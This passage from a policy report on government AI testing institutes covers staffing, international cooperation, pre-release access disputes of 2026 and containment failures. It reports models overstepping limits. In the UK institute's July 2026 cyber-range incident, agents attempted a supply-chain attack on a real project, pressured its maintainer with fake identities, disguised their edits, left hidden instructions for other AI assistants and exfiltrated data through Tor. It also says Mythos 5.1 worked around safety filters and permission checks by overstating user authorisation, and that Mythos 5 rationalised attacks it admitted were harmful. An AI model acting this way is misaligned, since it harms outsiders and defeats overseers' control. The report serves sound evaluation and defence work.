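| Security staff | 3 | $200,000 | $0.6m |
| Managers, lawyers and policy staff | 5 | $180,000 | $0.9m |
| **Total** | **35** | | **$10.0m** |

This team would have no money for computing or laboratory work. If it set aside 30% of the budget for those, it could afford only about 24 people. The size of the team also depends heavily on pay. At $500,000 per person, $10 million would pay for 20 people. DSIT and its agencies spent an average of about £84,000 ($113,000) per permanent employee in 2025–26. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 88 people, but probably few of them would be experienced machine-learning researchers.

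The UK institute evaluated more than 30 models in about two years from November 2023, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), an article by the technology trade association techUK. That is a workload of roughly one model every three and a half weeks. The actual pace varies a lot, because the institute tests some models before release and others afterwards, and companies don't space out their launches to suit testers. DSIT was still using the figure of "more than 30" in July 2026, when the true total was probably higher.

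At the British pace, the four biologists and chemists in the example would face a new model every three and a half weeks and have little time to develop new tests. If output were proportional to staff, a team a third the size of the UK institute would test one model every ten or eleven weeks. In practice it could test more, because a good set of tests takes months to build but can be used on many models. The UK institute had only about 30 researchers in May 2024, although it was testing less capable models then. A small team can test more models if it doesn't have to build everything itself.

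### What smaller institutes can borrow

Countries share work mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and was renamed in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

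In July 2025 the network published a joint exercise on testing agents. The UK, Singapore and Japan led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU and France were among those taking part. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the exercise, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security. It aimed to find better common ways of testing agents. That is harder than sharing a list of questions, because an agent's result depends on the tools it has and on every step it has already taken. Two institutes can therefore set the same task and run quite different tests.

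In February 2026 AISI reported that the network had reached a consensus that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but had not agreed on best practice for doing so. When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, guidance on agents was still to come.

The Seoul meeting did coincide with the network's first finished guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which carries the network's initials. An automated evaluation scores each of a model's answers without a person judging it directly, and often uses another language model as the marker. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to:

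- define the purpose of a test and choose suitable benchmarks
- keep results comparable, by controlling the settings under which a model answers and the criteria for scoring it
- draw out a model's ability over repeated attempts
- run the test, keep logs and find bugs

Comparability matters most to an institute that wants to rely on someone else's results. If Kenya and Canada test the same model, but Canada allows it ten times as much computing per question, the extra computing could explain a higher Canadian score. The guide covers only automated tests, so it is less useful for cyber ranges or experiments with human volunteers. It is also written partly for private evaluators. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes it as help for organisations that assess models for governments and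 businesses.

France's institute, INESIA, published advice that is particularly suited to small teams. It recommends that evaluators first identify the decision a test will inform and the results that would change it. They should then start with quick, cheap tests and investigate further only if those find something. A team of ten could use this approach to drop tests whose results no minister or developer is waiting for.

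Singapore's institute has concentrated on testing whole AI systems. According to AISI, the institute helped to lead the 2025 exercise and has since written guidance on the subject. Evaluators first identify the risks that matter for a particular system, then build a realistic test environment and a representative set of cases. They measure both the outcome and how the system reached it, using a mixture of fixed rules, language models and human judges. For example, the model behind a hospital's booking assistant may refuse to reveal a patient's records in conversation, while the assistant attaches those records to an email. A test of the model alone would miss the leak. This is a sensible speciality for a small country, because its own hospitals and banks can provide the systems to test, and the work doesn't require early access to a frontier model.

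Smaller institutes can also use free software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes already run their tests on Inspect, the UK institute's open-source framework. Another British tool, optstop, saves computing power by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough.

Smaller members of the network get useful methods for very little money, but those methods will mostly follow American and British priorities. The US centre hosted the network's December 2025 meeting in San Diego, and NIST (2026) noted that the emerging consensus reflected many of the centre's efforts, including its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. NIST also promised to keep advocating for American interests in the network.

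Some material is too sensitive to share widely. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about how they run their tests, but would hold back details such as working jailbreaks and test questions about biological weapons. Publishing them could help an attacker, and future models might learn the answers in training.

Governments can share more of this work through agreements between two countries. The British–American agreement of April 2024 was the most ambitious, since it covered joint testing, staff exchanges and shared access to models. The UK institute agreed to work with the French research institute Inria in February 2024 and announced a partnership with Canada's institute that May. An agreement with Australia followed in May 2026, and a joint statement with Germany in June. For a small institute, exchanging staff may be the most valuable part of such a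 deal, because a researcher who spends six months with an experienced team learns things that written guides don't cover. Access to unreleased models is harder to share, because it depends on the companies that own them.

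## Getting access to models before release

A developer keeps a closed model on its own computers and decides who can use it. Testers without legal powers therefore have to negotiate for access, and the terms can affect their results. They can also lose access for political reasons, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in September 2026, when the White House asked American companies to hold back new models until US agencies had reviewed them.

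### What testers need to ask for

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. Testers need one close to the version the public will get, because later training can add abilities or change the model's behaviour. An early snapshot is still useful because it leaves more time to fix problems. Ticong (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic gave government researchers models at several stages of development. Sharing several snapshots is probably best, as long as the developer explains what changed between them.

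Testers also need a version with its safeguards switched off, so they can tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations, but it passes requests about hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5 does far better on some of them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published account of how it tested the two models. A government that could use only Fable 5 would largely have measured the hacking ability of Opus 4.8, not Mythos 5. The UK institute tested Mythos 5 itself with the cyber safeguards disabled, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes. Testers still need the public version to find out how well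 the safeguards work.

The usage allowance matters because agents often complete a task on some attempts but not others. In April 2026 the UK institute found that Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, completed a 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. If its true success rate was 30%, testers who could run only one attempt would have a 70% chance of seeing it fail. The chance of seeing only failures would be 34% with three attempts and about 3% with ten.

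Attacking safeguards takes many attempts too. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

The same exercise shows why testers need to know a developer's rules for using the model. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks in the safeguards. Anthropic concluded that one was ordinary repair work, which its rules allow, and that the other ten consisted of requests that were each allowed on their own. Four of those ten led to a working exploit (a program that uses a software flaw), but only with help from a second, weaker model. Depending on how testers count, the safeguards failed 11 times, four times or not at all. A government also needs to know the developer's rules before it can decide whether they are too loose.

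Information about a model's training helps testers interpret high scores. If the developer trained the model on the test questions, the model may be repeating answers it has already seen.

Unless testers have permission to publish, the public sees only the findings that the developer chooses to mention. The testers and the developer should agree on this permission before testing starts, when neither knows whether the results will be embarrassing. The developer can reasonably ask testers to keep trade secrets out of a report.

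Developers take a risk when they grant this access, because a stolen copy without safeguards could be used to do much more harm than the public version. *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026) draws on the views of 39 experts. It includes a matrix of the types of access and their risks, and suggests ways to reduce those risks. A testing body could use the paper to decide which requests justify the extra security.

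### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. They were memorandums of understanding, which usually record what two sides intend to do and are hard to enforce. Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* reported that they provided for access to models before and after release. Wccftech's *Sovereign AI Plays Officially Arrive* quoted the terms as covering "major new models". That phrase may not cover updates such as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released less than three months after Mythos 5.

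On 5 May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic, to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The 2024 agreements covered AI safety research and testing, while the newer ones put more emphasis on national security and international competition.

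NIST said that developers frequently gave the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The May agreements also support testing in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the models would be tested there, but NIST's wording means only that they could be. Evaluators may be unable to share findings from classified tests with the public, or with company engineers who lack security clearance.

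The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the agreements. Companies had little reason to object, because taking part is voluntary. The announcement mentions no minimum testing time, no notice period for ending access and no right to publish results.

In early December 2026, the announcement was missing from the news list of NIST's testing centre, which still showed older and newer items. A bulletin that NIST emailed to subscribers carries the same news. The omission makes it harder for outsiders to check which companies' models the centre can test, but it may have an ordinary explanation and does not show that the agreements have ended.

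### What is known of the British arrangements

The UK institute's arrangements are also voluntary, and outsiders know even less about their terms. Most of what they do know comes from the companies. In September 2025 Anthropic said that government researchers had worked with early safeguards, non-public versions of its models and data from its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The company used their findings to improve its defences.

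OpenAI described similar work that month, and CyberScoop reported that British and American government researchers had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in both companies' models. Whittaker noted in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the UK institute had highlighted the value of "deep system access".

British ministers have been reluctant to say which models the institute receives. In January 2026 a parliamentarian noted that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This makes it hard to judge how well voluntary access works. When a company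 held back a model in September 2026, the public learned of it from the *Financial Times*.

### The suspension of September 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to expand access. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the same week.

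On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to three models the companies had launched on 22 September, but neither company confirmed this.

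| Model | Release date in 2026 | UK access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly withheld |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly withheld |

The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This makes some sense, because a model that is good at finding software flaws may find them in government networks, and each additional group with access adds to the risk of a leak. But Britain uses much of the same software, and its testers might find flaws that American testers miss.

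A senior official also told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That account is a little hard to reconcile with earlier cases. Quartz (2026) reported that the UK institute and the US government both attacked the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their June launch. The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra in early September.

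Perhaps the American reviewers had finished first in those cases. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that Executive Order 14409 also puts the US government's preview first. Under such a rule, the UK institute could still test a model before release, but it would have less time.

OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment on the request, and the British government avoided criticising them. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that the Cabinet Office had said earlier in the month that the institute continued to work closely with industry, "including Anthropic". Officials privately worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

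On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration was again allowing American developers to share models with the institute before release. The Straits Times relayed the story in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) but got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives or the companies. According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the reversal followed lobbying by Narayan. Butcher included Google DeepMind among the companies whose models the institute could test again, although the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

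Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days, which matches the gap between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The reported reversal came 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1. By then the companies had launched all the models in the table, so the institute could no longer test any of them before release.

Anthropic's system cards give the best idea of what the institute missed. The June card has sections on the institute's tests of cyber capability, safeguards and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), and on its findings about monitorability (how easily people can catch bad behaviour by watching the model's reasoning). The September card has no sections on UK tests. Contractors attacked the safeguards and the independent evaluator METR did some testing, but the cyber capability results came from Anthropic's internal tests.

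The missing monitorability tests may have been the biggest loss. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and at completing side tasks without detection. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A second team should check a finding like that, and the UK institute had done similar work on the previous model.

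The loss was only partial, because anyone could use Fable 5.1 after its release, and it has the same parameters as Mythos 5.1. But Fable 5.1's safeguards would have hidden some of its underlying ability from the testers. As Ticong noted, a later review also comes too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

### Relying on goodwill

Voluntary access has worked well for most of the UK institute's existence. Without a law requiring access, the institute got unfinished models and confidential information about their defences, and it found dozens of vulnerabilities. A legal duty might have produced less, because a company can obey a law while handing over only the minimum. Expert testing also benefits companies, because it finds weaknesses the companies can fix before an attacker finds them.

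Other public bodies have had less success with persuasion. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September only after months of talks, and it still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

The events of September strengthened the case against relying on goodwill. According to The Next Web, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that a body that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British AI strategy that relies on the testing institute beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal suggests the testing institute's position is somewhat stronger than he thought, though it could easily lose access again.

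Newton-Rex's solution would only partly have helped, because it was the US government that asked for the delay in September. An American company facing conflicting demands would probably put its own government first, particularly after the export controls of June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company took two models offline for everyone at the time because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. A British right of access would be of little use if the US banned a model's export.

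The UK therefore needs an understanding with the US government as well as with the companies. The two governments agreed in 2024 to test models jointly. If their teams started at the same time, the US would not have to wait for British results, and the UK institute would keep its testing time before release. The UK also has something to offer the US. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that the UK institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

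Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should also do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as helping British companies that assess AI systems. This is a sensible precaution, but it would not replace the chance to find a problem before launch.

### What open-weight models leave untested

Testers who have downloaded an open-weight model can run it as often as their computers allow, retrain it to remove its refusals and publish the results without asking the developer. No company or government can easily withdraw the model from them. The US centre has evaluated several Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3.

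However, testers usually have to wait for an open-weight model's public release, and they learn little about the filters and account checks that a company may add when it offers the model as an online service. The parameters also do not come with a full account of the training data. Because the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, a government that tested only open-weight models would be late to discover new abilities.

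### Models in use before any release

Most access arrangements focus on release, but a company can use a model internally long before then and may never release it to the public. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available and instead used it in a defensive cyber security programme with a limited set of partners. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues, in discussing the American controls, that restricting a model just before release does not slow or control the development of more capable ones.

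A model used only inside the company that developed it could still do harm, because the company may give the model access to its code, computers and research. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered whether a model with this kind of access could tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research.

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen quick assessments, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the model's system card on the personal wiki jc-aiwiki. In one assessment, staff replayed a week of real requests to the company's coding agents. A day is enough to catch some obvious problems, but an outside body could hardly set up its tests in that time.

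Anthropic also monitors models once they are in internal use. It caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model launched other agents with their permission checks disabled. All these cases together made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, which could still mean almost 100 in every million. The company found that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. The public knows about this behaviour only because Anthropic looked for it and published what it found.

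Government testers can get access to models at this stage if the developer agrees, as the US centre has done with unreleased models. Future agreements could have a company notify the testing body when it first gives a model access to its internal systems, whether or not it plans to release the model. The company would also provide a snapshot of the model and share reports of serious incidents. Internal use could begin before testing finished, and the testers could still warn the company while it was relying on the model.

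## Building a test environment that contains the models

Once a developer has granted access, testers need somewhere safe to run the model. An agent in a cyber test needs a computer, hacking tools and something to attack, and the testers must make sure it attacks nothing else. The UK's AI Security Institute failed to do this in July 2026, when agents in one of its tests targeted real people and organisations. The institute has published a fairly frank account of the failure, which can help other testing bodies avoid the same mistakes.

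### How one test run works

The institute runs many of its tests on Inspect, an open-source framework it released in 2024. In June 2026 it added the Engineering Playbook, a guide to the computer systems and working methods that surround Inspect. AISI divides a testing platform into five layers. *Evaluate* covers the tests, and *Isolate* covers the machines that contain the agents. *Connect* links researchers to the companies that supply the models, *Run* gives them computers and data, and *Scale* provides enough computing power to host the largest open-weight models.

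A run begins with a task. Suppose the testers want to know whether an agent can steal a file from a simulated company network. They write instructions that state the goal and list the parts of the network the agent may attack, and they limit how long it can work.

The model also needs tools, because on its own it can only produce text. Inspect passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results, and the model then chooses its next command. When AISI (2024) tested models on hacking challenges, it gave them a command line, a file editor and a program for running Python code. For harder challenges, it added the specialised software that human hackers use.

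The agent's commands run in a *sandbox*, a machine isolated from the testers' other systems. The sandbox holds the agent's tools and files, while a closed model usually stays with its developer. The Connect layer lets the testing body audit the requests that pass between the sandbox and the model and control their cost.

An agent may work for hours, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In long runs, the model therefore periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary, which is called *compaction*. Usually no one is available to answer the agent's questions. If it asks one, Inspect's standard agent program automatically tells it to proceed using its "best judgement".

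The software scores the run when it ends. In a capture-the-flag challenge, it only has to check whether the agent submitted the right string of text. Inspect also stores the transcript, and the institute has released two tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, for analysing long ones.

Both national institutes and private evaluators use Inspect. METR has built its own testing platform on top of it, and Apollo Research dropped its in-house framework after trying Inspect for three months. A companion project offers more than 200 ready-made tests. A new institute can start from these tools, but it still has to decide what the agents it tests may access.

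The UK's AI Security Institute had studied isolation before the incident. In March 2026 it released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests that measure whether agents can break out of a sandbox. In April it reported that an agent inside a sandbox had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures. On 7 July it described using frontier models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes. None of this work would have prevented the incident later that month, because the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and the agents had no need to break out.

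### The incident of July 2026

AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges to compare a new range with an existing one. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 actions that the test did not allow, across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic later confirmed that nine of those 10 runs involved Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
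| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **122** | **10** | **19** |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five. That rate is not a reliable estimate for ordinary use, because the testers had switched off the developers' filters and some of the tasks were faulty.

In the most serious case, an agent attempted a *supply-chain attack*, an attack on a target through software the target uses. It tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

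Agents also sent messages to real people and left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the accounts it had left behind and used them. Wiping the sandbox between runs would not have prevented this, because the agents stored things on public websites.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found the malicious code and declared a security incident. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days before anyone at the institute noticed.

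The institute has found no resulting real-world harm, and gives much of the credit to people outside the institute. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### What went wrong

The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a skilled human attacker would. It ran them in virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on real ones, to keep them away from its other systems. No agent tried to break out. The virtual machines therefore protected the institute, but there was no similar protection for anyone else. The institute already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so the cyber ranges, where agents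 were trying to hack into systems, had the weakest controls on internet access.

Some tasks were also misconfigured. In a number of runs, the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope. An agent that keeps trying in that position will probably consider options that the testers never intended. But this only partly explains the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

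The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the instructions did not forbid using the internet. The institute said it had not previously seen a need for such restrictions on models that developers had trained to behave well.

Nobody was watching the runs as they happened, either. The institute's general security monitoring, which checked for unusual traffic, detected the agent's activity only afterward. A monitor that followed each run in real time could have flagged or blocked the first fake account.

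The most basic cause was that the institute was too slow to revisit its decision to allow open internet access as models improved. It had made that decision for earlier models, when it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Any organisation that tests frontier models could make this mistake, because staff tend to reuse a set-up that has worked before. One way to avoid it would be to approve each set-up only for particular models, so that a more capable model automatically triggers a new review.

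Other testers had similar problems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation the same month. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems during cyber evaluations. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. A testing body that cuts off internet access has to check that the block works, preferably by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before each run.

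Finding past incidents is difficult too. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that included an incident from January 2026. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found no further cases as serious as the first four. The UK institute had scanned about 40,000 of its own past transcripts for similar behaviour by August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

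### The pause and the repairs

After the incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. It would add finer network controls to its cyber ranges and require testers to justify any internet access. It would introduce monitoring that could flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. It would also redesign its evaluations to assume that a capable model may overstep its task, and check that agents could solve each task by the intended route.

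On 1 October the institute announced that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluation work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the National Cyber Security Centre helped. The most dangerous tests had been on hold for about two months, during which companies released several important models. Such a delay is a serious problem for a testing body whose main value is that it tests models early, and a good reason to build the controls before an incident forces a pause.

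The institute calls this work a first phase. It has asked METR to review the incident independently, and was giving METR access to the transcripts in October. Setup errors have continued. In December the institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that a setup error had given the model a head start. An error like this mainly affects the score, but the faulty tasks in July show that a setup error can also make an agent more likely to misbehave.

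The wider problem continued in October 2026. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events that month in which agents probed the research organisation's live site and impersonated its staff during an evaluation involving Trajectory Labs. The agents did not reach any private data.

In November the Australian government published advice for anyone running such tests. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, giving agents passwords and keys that expire quickly, and practising how to shut a test down. It also warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. The advice is sensible, and a small institute could follow most of it cheaply.

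### How often models do this

The institute wanted to know whether the July behaviour was a fluke, but it could not reasonably repeat the test on the open internet. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) simulated the whole environment instead. Whenever the agent issued a command, another language model generated a realistic result, so the agent's actions could not reach a real computer. This let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release, while the riskiest cyber evaluations were still on hold.

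The researchers used 100 scenarios. Each gave the agent a hard cyber challenge, a list of permitted targets, and internet access that appeared to be on by accident. Most scenarios opened with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers switched off OpenAI's cyber filters, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, and recorded which stage each agent reached, from researching an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code.

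GPT-6 Astra reached the final stage in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Some runs ended while the agent was still trying to create a fake account, so the rates might have been higher with more time.

The researchers also tried adding one sentence to the instructions in the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The number of runs with unsanctioned attacks fell from 26 out of 50 to 4 out of 49. Every testing body should include a sentence like this, since it is easy to add. But a failure rate of 8% is far too high for the sentence to be the only protection, even in scenarios chosen because the model misbehaved in them most often.

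In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while the two older models never asked. Inspect always sent an automatic reply about using its best judgement, and GPT-6 Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs. The testing software is partly at fault, and testers could fix it with an automatic reply stating that nobody has read the question and that the agent does not have permission.

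In October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which reports results for eight models in the same type of simulation. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason for stopping in the remaining runs. The researchers took these reasons from the model's written reasoning.

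| Model | Runs reaching the final stage | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
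| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be too difficult. A more capable model with the same tendencies might well have gone ahead.

The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are encouraging but hard to interpret. These models suspected they were in a test of their behaviour much more often than Mythos 5 did, and models that suspect this generally don't attack. The low rates may therefore reflect better behaviour or a better ability to spot the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89% of runs, it stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated, and it might act more cautiously if it thought the targets were real.

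### Why Mythos 5 attacked

During the July incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and wrote that they were part of the exercise. If this had been an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by going back to the moment just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They edited the summary it was working from to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The agent then continued in a simulated environment.

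The researchers also asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that it would, and that the attack was out of scope. Yet the model continued the attack in all 25 runs that included all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. In this experiment, an explicit order stopped the model far more often than facts from which it could have concluded that it should stop.

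Of the seven models compared this way, all except Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would cause harm. The result depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

The paper attributes this to "motivated reasoning", in which Mythos 5 reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue with its task. For example, it often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The paper identifies 15 types of bad argument, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

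Some of this may also have a more innocent explanation. Mythos 5 had probably been trained on many simulated targets, so it may have had good reason to expect another one. But that doesn't explain why it carried on when it could say, if asked, that the target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for completing tasks even when its reasoning was poor. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since they don't have the details of Anthropic's training. They also rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached its decisions.

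### Realism or containment

The institute had good reason to allow open internet access, because real attackers can download tools and look things up, and a test that cuts the agent off may underestimate the danger. But no test result justifies an attack on a stranger, and testers can get much of the same information from safer set-ups.

| Set-up | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
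| Cyber range with open internet | What an agent can do with an attacker's resources | The agent can harm outsiders |
| Cyber range with a restricted network | Whether an agent can carry out a working attack on the range | The agent lacks some of an attacker's resources |
| Fully simulated environment | Whether an agent chooses to attack outsiders | The agent may notice, and its code never really runs |

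A restricted network is probably the best default for measuring capability. Testers could install common tools in advance and provide copies of public software libraries inside the range for anything else. The test would still lose some realism, and testers should say so when they report a score. If they decide a question requires the open internet, someone should watch the run and be able to stop it.

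The fully simulated environment is better for studying whether a model stays within limits, because testers can give it a chance to cause harm without putting anyone at risk. Its weakness will probably grow as models get better at recognising simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when a model writes that nothing is real, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while it was targeting a real person.

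An agent's motivated reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it, because the monitor may accept a false claim that the target is simulated. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed one of the company's earlier incidents for this reason. A rule that blocks all traffic to outside addresses does not depend on the agent's explanation. In July, unusual network traffic exposed the agent, so testers should monitor what an agent does as well as what it writes. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

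## Measuring cyber capability

The UK's AI Security Institute measures AI models' hacking ability using short puzzles, estimates of how long a task a model can complete alone, and simulated networks called cyber ranges. During 2026, the best models came close to the limit of what these tests can measure. In April, a model completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network for the first time, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. By December, two models were breaking into a much better protected network in every run they finished.

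### Short puzzles

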